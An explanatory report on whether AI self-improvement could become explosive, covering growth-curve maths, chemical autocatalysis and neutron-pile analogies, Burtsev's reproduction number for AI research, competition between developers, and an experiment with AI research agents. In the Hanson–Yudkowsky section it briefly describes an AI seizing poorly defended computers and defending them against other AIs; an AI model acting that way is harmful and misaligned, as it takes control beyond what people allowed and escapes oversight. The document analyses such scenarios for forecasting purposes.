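METR's time horizon resembles the mean time between failures. An AI with an infinite time horizon could complete tasks like those in the test perfectly at any length, but it might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Effective compute has a similar weakness, because even unlimited computing power might not make today's kinds of AI good at work whose quality no program can reliably score. An AI could therefore reach infinity on either measure and still be below human level at some tasks.

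The choice of zero also affects how fast progress appears to grow. Scores of 10, 20, 40 and 80 double each time, but adding 100 to each gives 110, 120, 140 and 180, which grow by 9, 17 and 29 per cent, so the same progress looks super-exponential. Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate the growth exponent from test results on a scale that they set to zero at a chosen date, and they maintain that shifting or stretching the scale leaves their tests unchanged. Such changes do not affect whether capability reaches infinity, but they can affect an exponent measured over a limited period. Capability indices with an arbitrary zero therefore cannot show on their own whether AI progress is faster than exponential.

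### What a limited run of data can reveal

Even with an agreed scale, the early part of a curve is a poor guide to its later course. In the first table of this section, the A log A and kA² curves differ by less than 5 per cent throughout the first year, while capability more than triples. Less than six months later, the kA² curve reaches infinity, while the A log A curve is at about 19.

An older model shows how little warning people might have. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each addition to human knowledge multiplies computer speed, and that people add knowledge at a steady rate while computers add it in proportion to their speed. In this model, computer speed grows almost exactly exponentially for a long time, then becomes infinite. If speed had been doubling every two years, it would be only about 14 per cent above that trend six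 years before becoming infinite, and less than 60 per cent above it three years before.

Moravec called the assumption about knowledge surely too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. But he found that much weaker assumptions still produce the infinity. It occurs if speed rises as the square of knowledge, perhaps because better knowledge leads to both faster computers and more of them. If speed is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no infinity.

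The 1960 forecast of an infinite world population is a real test of such a fit. *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, extended the growth of the previous two thousand years to an infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that they fitted the curve to 24 estimates of past population, the latest from 1958, and that population was still ahead of it in 1994. Yet according to *1960*, an essay on the forecast, population stopped growing hyperbolically in 1961. A total can stay close to a curve for decades after its growth rate has changed, so the growth rate shows a departure from the curve much earlier.

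Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* re-examined the claim of hyperbolic growth with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. It found slow exponential growth at first, then a gradual acceleration, and from about 1700 a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. The hyperbola described more than two centuries of growth well, even though growth could not follow it forever. Growth had to leave the curve by the 2010s at the latest, because the curve required population to double between 2010 and 2020, and human generations last decades. It left about half a century earlier than that, and the data up to 1958 gave no sign that it would.

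Measuring the growth exponent directly has the same problem. If capability A grows at a rate of A log A, the exponent at any moment is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.43 when A is 10 and 1.07 when A is a million. Every measurement would be above 1, but capability would never become infinite. Ord gives the example of an AI whose monthly growth rises from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent. If the rate kept rising by 10 points a month, growth would be super-exponential but would never reach infinity. He accepts an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it, since growth at higher levels could make up for a weak period or undo a strong one.

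A run of data can still show that the growth rate has risen, and it can rule out curves that are much too slow or too fast for the period it covers. The data are more informative when they include the generation time. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on problems whose answers a computer can check. These reports would make it possible to put an upper bound on near-term growth without choosing the right equation. For example, if a full round takes at least three months and never more than doubles capability, then capability can grow at most sixteenfold over four rounds, which would take at least a year.

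## When feedback amplifies small gains

Very different growth curves can look alike for years, so it helps to trace one small gain through the feedback loop. If it leads to larger and larger gains instead of dying away, the loop has an autocatalytic instability, and a very small change can eventually alter the whole course of progress.

### Autocatalysis in chemistry

The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald introduced the word "autocatalysis" in 1890 for reactions that speed up as they go. *Autocatalyses* (Plasson, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an ester breaking down in water. Acid speeds up the breakdown, which produces more acid.

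The simplest autocatalytic reaction is

A + X → 2X

Here a molecule of X turns a molecule of the ingredient A into another X. (In this notation X, not A, plays the part that capability plays in AI.) If a and x are the amounts of each, X grows at the rate

dx/dt = k a x

While A is plentiful, a barely changes and X grows exponentially. The reaction slows as A runs low and stops when none is left, so the full growth of X follows an S-curve.

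In second-order autocatalysis, two molecules of X act together, as in A + 2X → 3X, and the rate becomes k a x². While A is plentiful, this is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so X grows faster than exponentially. The table compares the two reactions when X starts as 0.1 per cent of the mixture and initially grows at a rate that would double it in an hour.

| Share of the mixture that is X | Time taken by A + X → 2X | Time taken by A + 2X → 3X |
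|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 hours | 1.30 hours |
| 50% | 10.0 hours | 1.45 hours |
| 99% | 16.6 hours | 1.46 hours |

The second-order reaction takes 78 minutes to reach 1 per cent, then only nine more to reach 50 per cent. With an endless supply of A, the amount of X would become infinite after 87 minutes. Three molecules rarely collide at once, so real reactions reach higher orders through a series of steps.

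Plasson and colleagues define autocatalysis by a general equation, dx/dt = kxⁿ + f, in which f covers everything that happens without the feedback. A large f can hide the feedback. *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems* describes a "background reaction" that makes X without help from X. In its equation, X grows linearly when the background reaction dominates and exponentially when the feedback does. Suppose the background reaction makes 100 units an hour and the existing X adds 1 per cent of its own amount each hour. After 10 hours, the total is 5 per cent more than the background reaction would have made alone, but after 500 hours it is 29 times as much.

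Plasson and colleagues count a process as autocatalytic only if the feedback far outweighs the background reaction, which in AI corresponds to human research. By that standard, a field in which people still make most of the progress would not yet qualify.

Autocatalysis does not always make a system unstable. In a flow reactor, fresh A flows in while the mixture flows out, so X persists only if it copies itself at least as fast as the flow removes it. Suppose each molecule of X makes two copies an hour. If molecules stay in the reactor for 20 minutes on average, each makes only two-thirds of a copy before it leaves, and a trace of X soon disappears. If they stay for 40 minutes, each makes one and a third copies, and the trace multiplies until it has used up so much A that each molecule makes only one copy before leaving.

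The order of the reaction also determines what happens to small differences. Plasson and colleagues report that when several versions of X compete for the same A, all of them survive if the order is below 1. At an order of exactly 1, the version that copies itself fastest drives out the rest. Above 1, the version that was most abundant at the start wins, even if its lead was tiny.

### Neutrons and the threshold

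In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. The disturbance dies away if the pile is too small, but if the pile is large enough, it can grow until it destroys the pile. Turing asked whether minds and machines had a similar threshold.

Yudkowsky's example of Fermi's pile shows how sharp such a threshold can be. Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then stabilized. After the last pull, it kept rising until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later. At one doubling every two minutes, that is about a 16,000-fold increase.

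The levelling off follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose one stray neutron enters a pile in every generation, and each neutron produces k new ones on average.

| k | Neutrons after 1,000 generations | After 10,000 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 632 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 1,717 | 22 million | No limit |

Between the last two rows, k rises by only 0.2 per cent. After 1,000 generations the neutron levels differ by less than a factor of three, but after 10,000 they differ by a factor of about 22,000. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* clarifies that the analogy concerns this change within a single pile, not how much more powerful nuclear weapons were than earlier explosives.

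The analogy is flawed because capability, which is what multiplies in AI research, also affects the strength of the feedback. In a pile, the arrangement of uranium and graphite sets k, and the neutrons multiply without changing it. A more capable AI might strengthen the loop by making its research easier to use, or weaken it by using up the easy improvements.

### A reproduction number for AI research

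Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences includes both effects in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He measures capability, x, by how cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks to a given standard. The scale is logarithmic, so each 1 per cent fall in cost adds about 0.01 to x. Capability then follows a delayed equation:

dx/dt = b f(x(t)) e^Φ(x(t−τ))

The baseline pace, b, depends on people, money and chips. The function f falls as research gets harder. The last factor, the boost that AI gives to research, depends on capability at an earlier time, t − τ, because developers need time τ to turn an improvement into a working successor.

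Burtsev's model describes the effect of a 1 per cent improvement with three quantities:

- The recursive gain, a, is the percentage by which the improvement would raise later research productivity if nothing went to waste.
- The operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that boost that survives testing, training and deployment.
- The frontier hardening, σ, is the percentage by which the improvement makes further research less productive.

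The reproduction number is the feedback that developers actually realise, divided by the hardening:

R = χa/σ

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement could raise later research productivity by 0.6 per cent, but only half of that boost survives. The realised feedback, χa, is then 0.3. If σ is 0.2, R is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so small gains grow. If a backlog of human reviews cut the surviving fraction from 0.5 to 0.3, R would fall to 0.9 and small gains would die away.

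Closure can be high even when people remain heavily involved, if they put nearly every useful result into the next model. A fully autonomous system would have low closure if most of its work failed testing.

The threshold at 1 comes from following a small extra gain, ξ, while capability advances at a speed v:

dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t−τ)

The first term is the slowdown from being ahead, where research is harder. The second is the boost from the extra capability that existed one delay ago. If R is below 1, the slowdown outweighs the boost and ξ shrinks, while above 1 ξ grows. The speed v multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect which one is larger. Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold for what they call self-sustaining acceleration.

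### How the threshold relates to p and r

Burtsev does not relate his threshold to the growth exponent, p, or to the returns to research, r. The following derivation is not in his paper. Suppose there is no delay, and that the realised feedback, g = χa, and the hardening, σ, are constant. His equation becomes

dx/dt = b e^((g−σ)x)

Let A now stand for capability on an ordinary scale, so that x = log A. The speed dA/dt is A times dx/dt, which gives

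dA/dt = b A^(1+g−σ)

The growth exponent is therefore p = 1 + g − σ. It exceeds 1 exactly when g exceeds σ, which is also when R exceeds 1. In the example above, p is 1.1.

Jones's equation gave p = 1 + λ − β for research done entirely by AI. The exponent λ corresponds to g and β to σ, so R = λ/β = r. With no delay and constant coefficients, R = 1, p = 1 and r = 1 are the same threshold.

If AI does only part of the research, or if much of its work is wasted, R can be below 1 even when r, which economists estimate from human research, is well above 1. An r of 1.2 therefore would not show that today's loop is unstable.

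A fixed delay leaves the threshold at 1 but rules out infinite capability at a finite date, as any minimum generation time does in Ord's analysis.

### Why an unstable loop can look ordinary

An unstable loop may still amplify gains very slowly. In Burtsev's model, a small gain grows at a yearly rate u that satisfies

u + vσ = vχa e^(−uτ)

The product vσ is the rate at which research productivity falls as the field advances. The table shows how long a small gain takes to double when R is 1.5 and v and σ stay constant.

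| Research productivity halves every | Time to double with no delay | Time to double with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 years | 21 years |
| Year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Month | 2 months | 13 months |
| Limit as research speeds up indefinitely | 0 | 10 months |

Research productivity in semiconductors fell at close to the pace in the first row. A loop advancing at that pace could be well above the threshold, yet a small gain would still take two decades to double. The instability would be hard to notice from the loop's overall growth.

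When research is fast, the delay becomes the main constraint. The amplification rate cannot exceed

ln R/τ

For an R of 1.5 and a half-year delay, the growth rate is 0.405/0.5, or 0.81 a year. The extra gain then grows by 50% each half-year cycle, which multiplies it by 2.25 each year. More researchers or chips cannot raise this rate unless they also shorten the cycle or raise R. This limit applies only to the extra gain, and capability as a whole may be growing much faster for other reasons.

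Davidson and Houlden's central values are an R of 1.2 after full automation and research productivity that halves about eight times a year. With a half-year delay, a small gain would take about two and a half years to double. But by their figures, r would fall below 1 within a few months, so the loop would have little time to amplify the gain.

Fast progress therefore does not prove that a loop is unstable. A company that doubles its staff and chips may progress much faster, but if R was 0.5 before, it can still be 0.5 afterwards, and each gain would then lead to smaller ones.

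A better test would follow one improvement through several development cycles. In the fast-research limit, a 1 per cent gain leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 per cent if R is 0.5, and of 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 per cent if R is 1.5. Many other improvements arrive during the same cycles, so researchers would have to separate their effects. Burtsev notes that existing tests of AI research skills do not measure how an improvement affects the productivity of later AI development.

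### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev also simulates a loop whose strength changes as capability rises. He sets present capability at 0, the limit of the current research approach at 1, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at 0.5, and superintelligence, which is much more capable, at 0.8. Closure rises from 0.5 towards 1 as AI improves, while research productivity falls with the square of the remaining room for improvement. The delay is half a year in every scenario, and only the recursive gain, a, differs.

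The two columns for R in the table follow from his formula, R = aχ(1−x)/2.

| Scenario | a | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak instability | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

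Burtsev offers these dates as illustrations, not forecasts. He writes that the recursive gain, the hardening exponent and the steepness of the rise in closure are "not presently constrained by direct empirical estimates". He chose values that produce different kinds of behaviour. The two fastest scenarios start with R above 1, so they assume the loop is already unstable today.

The scenario without feedback is also questionable. Burtsev set its pace so that AGI arrives in 2050, in line with surveys of AI experts. Those experts presumably expected AI to help with research to some extent, so adding feedback to a scenario based on their forecasts may count that help twice.

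The long wait for superintelligence depends on how quickly research is assumed to get harder. If research productivity fell in proportion to the remaining room for improvement instead of its square, and AGI still took 24 years, superintelligence without feedback would take 56 years in total instead of 96. Feedback could then save much less time.

The comparison between rows is more useful than the dates. In the smooth scaling scenario, R never exceeds 0.18, yet feedback brings AGI forward by almost three years and superintelligence by 22, so even a stable loop can make a large difference. In every scenario, feedback saves more time in reaching superintelligence than in reaching AGI, because its effects accumulate.

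In the transient takeoff, the initial pace of research is a poor guide to when AGI arrives. R is 1.5 from the first day, but research starts so slowly that a small gain would take about 18 years to double at that pace. Research speeds up as capability rises, and the simulated AI reaches AGI in less than half that time.

### How a period of amplification ends

In the simulations, amplification ends because research becomes too hard. As capability approaches 1, σ rises without limit while the feedback stays finite, so R must eventually fall below 1. This happens at a capability of about 0.30 in the weak instability scenario, well before AGI. In the transient takeoff it happens at about 0.67, between AGI and superintelligence, and in the rapid transition at about 0.87. Capability continues to rise after R falls below 1.

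A new research approach could start another period of amplification. Suppose the AI in the weak instability scenario has reached 0.8, where R is about 0.3, and a breakthrough then moves the limit from 1 to 2. The remaining room grows from 0.2 to 1.2, and R jumps to about 1.8. Such a field could have several bursts with slower periods between them, so a slowdown would not prove that no more bursts would follow.

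A shortage of chips or electricity can delay the results without changing R. Burtsev's example uses the weak instability scenario and assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI and that supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. If supply is eight times what AGI needs when AGI arrives, it stays ahead of demand. If it is only twice that amount, it takes nearly 16 years to reach the level superintelligence needs, about four years longer than the software takes. The 28 per cent growth rate is very cautious. At the recent rate of about 3.3-fold a year, a hundredfold increase would take less than four years.

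### Where the chemical analogy fails

AI researchers seem to rarely use the word "autocatalytic". It does not appear in Burtsev's paper, which calls a loop above the threshold "self-amplifying" or "supercritical". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the most dramatic form of self-improvement as "hyperbolic, i.e., super-exponential". Plasson and colleagues object to using "autocatalysis" loosely for any positive feedback, as happens in economics.

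The analogy works best for a labour explosion. Copies of one AI model resemble molecules of X because they all do the same work, and more efficient software allows more copies to run. The analogy is weaker when the AI becomes more intelligent. Molecules of X are identical whether they form early or late in the reaction, but a later AI model might do research that no number of earlier ones could do.

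Running out of easy improvements to AI is like running out of the reactant A, except that a chemist can measure how much A is left and knows that the reaction cannot create more. Nobody knows how many improvements to AI remain, and research can open up new ones.

Chemists can also rerun a reaction with more X at the start to see whether it goes faster. AI research happens only once, but a company could run a limited version of this experiment by giving similar teams models of different ability and comparing their progress.

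The flow reactor is a closer match to AI research than the closed flask is, because both the reactor and AI research depend on whether gains multiply faster than something else removes them. But the chemist sets the reactor's flow from outside. AI companies decide how much to delegate to AI, how carefully to review its work and how soon to train a successor, and each decision can change R while the loop is running.

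## Whether improvement stays uniform across capabilities and developers

The reproduction number describes a single loop that improves a single capability. But several companies run their own loops, and every AI system is better at some tasks than at others. The exponent p, which determines the growth curve, also partly determines whether the gaps between companies and between capabilities close, persist or grow.

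### How a lead changes on different curves

Suppose two developers never learn from each other, and each one's capability A follows dA/dt = kA^p with the same k and p. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). If p is above 1, this rate is higher for the more capable developer, so its relative lead grows. If p is 1, both grow at the same rate and the ratio between them stays fixed. If p is below 1, the less capable developer grows at a higher rate and the ratio shrinks towards 1.

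In an example made for this report, one developer starts at 1 and the other at 1.1, with k = 1 and p = 2. The solution is then A = A₀/(1 − A₀t), so at t = 0.9 the follower has reached 10 and the leader 110.

| p | Follower at t = 0.9 | Leader at t = 0.9 | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 2.71 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

The absolute gap widens in all three cases, even when p is 0.5, where it rises from 0.1 to 0.14. Claiming that one developer is pulling away therefore means little without saying how the gap is measured.

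Both developers follow the same growth curve, so the follower reaches each level of capability a fixed time after the leader. When p is 2, that delay stays at about 0.09, while the ratio of their capabilities grows from 1.1 to 11. The ratio grows because the leader gains more during the delay as growth speeds up. A four-month lead makes the leader 26 per cent more capable if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. This is why Ord expects self-improvement to widen such gaps.

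A developer's lead can also grow because it has more chips or better researchers, and so a higher k. Its relative lead grows without limit if p is 1 but levels off if p is 0.5. In the second case, a developer with twice the k ends up with four times the capability. Unequal growth therefore doesn't prove that the exponent p is above 1.

### Mutual inhibition in chemistry

Rivals can also hold each other back. In 1953 the physicist Charles Frank used this effect to explain why living things rely on only one of two mirror-image forms of many molecules. *Nonlinear aspects of astrobiological research* (2008) sets out his model as three reactions:

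D + S → 2D

L + S → 2L

D + L → DL

D and L are the two forms, and S is the ingredient from which each makes copies of itself. In the last reaction, which Frank called mutual antagonism, D and L combine into an inactive pair and drop out of the system. If the supply of S stays constant, the amounts follow

dD/dt = mD − nDL

dL/dt = mL − nDL

where m is the rate of copying and n the strength of the inhibition. The two forms can stay in balance at m/n each, but the balance is unstable. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the inhibition, so the difference between D and L grows exponentially while the two forms continue to remove each other in equal amounts.

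As an example with invented numbers, suppose each form alone would double every hour and the mixture starts near its balance point, with 50.5 per cent D and 49.5 per cent L. D outnumbers L by 3.6 to 1 after six hours, 167 to 1 after eight, and about 28,000 to 1 after nine.

Each form copies itself in proportion to its own amount, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Copying alone would have kept the ratio between the forms constant, and *A noise-induced mechanism for biological homochirality of early life self-replicators* (2015) confirms that it stays constant if simple decay replaces the inhibition. Mutual inhibition can therefore turn a tiny lead into dominance even when growth is only exponential. The same paper argues that random fluctuations can let one form take over without any inhibition, so early luck may matter too.

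According to *Autocatalytic Models for the Origin of Biological Homochirality* (2019), Frank ended his article by saying that a laboratory demonstration "may not be impossible". The chemist Kenso Soai and his colleagues reported a case of such amplification in 1995. *Chemical Mechanisms of Prebiotic Chirality Amplification* reports that they started with a catalyst containing 52.5 per cent of one form and obtained a product containing 69.5 per cent. They used each product as the catalyst for the next run, and the fourth run gave 95 per cent.

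Among AI companies, the counterpart of mutual inhibition would be a leader that takes customers, staff and chips from its rivals. But a company also slows itself down as it uses up its own easy improvements. *Spontaneous Emergence of Homochiral Suspensions from Racemic Solutions via Stochastic Nucleation* includes both mutual inhibition and self-inhibition in its version of Frank's model. In equations of this type, one mirror-image form takes over if the two inhibit each other more than they inhibit themselves, and both survive if self-inhibition is stronger. Which effect is stronger among AI companies is an open question, and the answer may change as the supply of chips and customers grows.

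### Spillovers between capabilities

Capabilities inside one AI system are more likely to help each other than to compete. Skill at programming, for instance, lets a system run more experiments, which may improve its judgement about research. An original example shows what such spillovers do. Let x be skill at programming and y skill at choosing research directions, with

dx/dt = 0.48x + 0.10y

dy/dt = 0.08x + 0.10y

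or, as a matrix of coefficients,

| Effect on | From x | From y |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of x | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Growth of y | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Without the spillovers (0.10 from y to x and 0.08 from x to y), x would grow at 48 per cent a year and y at 10 per cent, and after ten years x would be 45 times y. With the spillovers, the ratio of x to y approaches five. At that ratio, x grows at 0.48 + 0.10/5 = 0.50 a year and y at 0.08 × 5 + 0.10 = 0.50, so the ratio stays constant. This shared growth rate is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix.

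| Year | x | y | Growth rate of x | Growth rate of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 58% | 18% |
| 5 | 14 | 4.0 | 51% | 38% |
| 10 | 176 | 37 | 50% | 48% |
| 20 | 26,200 | 5,250 | 50% | 50% |

The growth rates of x and y converge, but their levels stay far apart. With weaker spillovers, the growth rates still converge, but the final gap is wider. If the effect of x on y were only a tenth as strong, both would eventually grow at about 48 per cent a year, with x nearly 50 times as large as y.

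Whether progress looks uniform could therefore depend on whether one measures growth rates or skill levels. In year 20, x and y grow at the same rate, but their skill levels differ fivefold. The example also assumes that x can keep growing however far y falls behind. If research needs both, y becomes a bottleneck and slows x down.

### Research that a computer can check

A likely cause of uneven progress is that computers can check some kinds of work and not others. If a task has a score, an agent can keep changing its code until the score rises, and developers can train a model on thousands of scored attempts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites several such tasks at which agents have beaten human experts, including training small language models and using weak models to train stronger ones. The paper points out that raising a score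 step by step cannot show an agent which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle a question, or when to abandon an approach.

Their own experiment on unpublished NeurIPS papers, which Salvaggio cites, tested that second kind of work. One of its two research questions was how the personas that language models adopt are structured, and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built to handle. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. They could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished.

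The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran them. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed eleven collaborators beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

The research itself was poor. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave one result a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale like those used for conference reviews, both clear rejections. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few possible signals of changed data and found that none worked. It concluded that no useful signal existed inside the model, which one of the original researchers called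 "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half their budget for model use unused.

The agents also failed to use good advice. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. They responded to the reviewer by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of rethinking their methods.

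AI may be able to recognise bad research before it can do good research. If so, developers could use AI reviews as the missing score to train models to do better, and open-ended research would become more like checkable work. The experiment cannot establish that AI has this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts.

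Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and had been attached to their own approaches for months. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, so a fault in the original setup is a less likely explanation. More importantly, the experiment measured ability at only one moment. It found a wide gap between engineering and judgement, but such a gap can persist while both improve at the same rate, as in the example of x and y. OpenAI's results on its internal research tasks, which had barely improved by July 2026, are more direct evidence of slow growth. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, and a series of such tests would show whether judgement is catching up.

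They also do not know how much of the progress in leading AI systems depends on open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from improving well-defined scores, engineering skill alone could keep the feedback loop running quickly, and poor judgement would matter less than these failures suggest.

### Whether skill at AI research carries over

A real system could become excellent at AI research while remaining mediocre at medicine or law, whereas Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that excels in every field.

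Improvement in AI research could carry over to other fields that use the same skills. Biology, for example, also uses programming, statistics and reading technical papers. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives this idea limited support, because the agents' engineering skills worked on two research questions they had never seen. But the agents' judgement did not keep up with their engineering skills even within AI research, which is a reason to doubt that it would in more distant fields.

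The results of AI research could also carry over to other fields, even if the researcher's skills do not. If an AI discovered a training method that needs only a tenth as many examples, the method could produce better models for medicine even if that AI knew nothing about medicine. This route seems stronger, because much of AI research aims at general methods of learning. But these methods still need data, which can be slow to collect. A better training method would not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

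Davidson and colleagues model what happens if progress carries over strongly between linked research sectors. Their model does not measure how strongly it carries over between AI research and other fields, and direct evidence is scarce.

AI has improved at skills that have little to do with AI research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best score on a test about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. But this gain could have come from more image data or larger models as easily as from gains in AI research skills carrying over to other skills.

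### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Differences between developers raise a further possibility, which is that one project could outrun all the others. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the posts. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.)

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company keeps its improvements secret and continues until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools have always helped to improve other tools, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history have substantially changed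 the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's closest real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that the outcome would have been much different even if Engelbart had visited the future and seen modern software. He thought effective tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that no small team can supply them all.

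Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought recursivity, together with the way past gains lead to further gains, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers share documents but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that improves AI changes the system that does the thinking. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea and did not see why AI systems would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

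Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about much else. Hanson listed conditions under which the leading competitor gets far ahead, for instance when past wins make the next one easier, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when the first to arrive can easily seize a resource. Leads stay smaller when competitors can copy one another, share standards or need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added the case of an AI that takes over poorly defended computers and then defends them against other AIs, which would be a severe form of the inhibition in Frank's model.

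Hanson also compared past transitions and observed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any rival, while farming and industry spread with much smaller gaps between winners and losers. He attributed the smaller gaps mainly to information leaking more easily, which he took as a good sign for the future.

A great deal of knowledge has leaked from AI developers so far. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. These cases look much more like Hanson's picture than like UberTool. But people did most of the research in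 them, while Yudkowsky's argument concerns a self-improvement loop strong enough to outpace the leaks. They are therefore evidence against one developer breaking away early, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation.

### Developers that learn from one another

Leaks also affect how strong feedback is across the industry. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends the reproduction number to several developers with a matrix. Each entry is the further gain that an improvement at one developer causes at another, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research there. The network's reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix.

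To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.8, so the gains of either would die away if it worked alone, and that each also receives 0.3 of the other's gains. If both improve by 1 per cent, each then gains a further 0.8 per cent from its own work and 0.3 per cent from the other's, or 1.1 per cent in total. The pair therefore has a reproduction number of 1.1 and is unstable, although each developer would be stable alone.

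The table shows what happens when only the first developer makes a 1 per cent gain. This assumes that both developers' development cycles are equally long, and that research is fast enough that the length of the cycle determines the pace.

| Cycles later | Gain at the first developer | Gain at the second developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0 | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.80% | 0.30% | 1.10% |
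| 2 | 0.73% | 0.48% | 1.21% |
| 5 | 0.82% | 0.79% | 1.61% |
| 10 | 1.30% | 1.30% | 2.59% |

The total grows by 10 per cent each cycle, but the difference between the developers halves. The spillovers that push the pair above the threshold also shrink the first developer's lead. Instability in the industry therefore doesn't imply that one company's lead will grow.

Copying between developers can make the industry's feedback self-sustaining only if each learns from the other. If the second developer copies the first but the first learns nothing in return, the network's reproduction number stays at 0.8, however much the second copies. One-way copying still keeps the follower close to the leader.

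Burtsev simulates three larger networks. In the closed network, the leading laboratory starts at the threshold of 1, the other two start below it, and the three exchange little. In the open network, all three developers start below 1 but exchange a lot. The network of rival blocs has the most resources and the slowest exchange. The table gives research effort relative to his single-developer scenario of weak instability.

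| Network | Research effort | Delay in the loop | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 8.97 | 4.45 |

Capability diverges gradually among the closed laboratories as small differences in internal feedback accumulate. The blocs reach AGI first, but the open network overtakes them and reaches superintelligence first, despite having the least effort. Burtsev calls all the settings illustrative. He also changes effort, delay and strength of exchange at the same time, so the table cannot show how much of the difference comes from openness.

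A more basic omission is harm from competition. The matrix contains no negative numbers, so a rival's gain can only help a company or have no effect on it. In Frank's model, by contrast, rivals share nothing and only inhibit each other. AI companies both help and inhibit each other, because they read one another's papers and compete for the same chips. Even if ideas spread easily between companies, the weaker ones could still run out of money and be forced out.

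### The lag of open models

The best measurements of differences between developers compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI used its general capability index to calculate how long it had been since that day's best open model would have matched the leading closed model, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score must exceed the closed model's.

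Epoch AI also measured how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. This comparison overlaps with the one between open and closed models because many of the leading open models are Chinese. All the figures in the table are Epoch's.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months on average |
| Open and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
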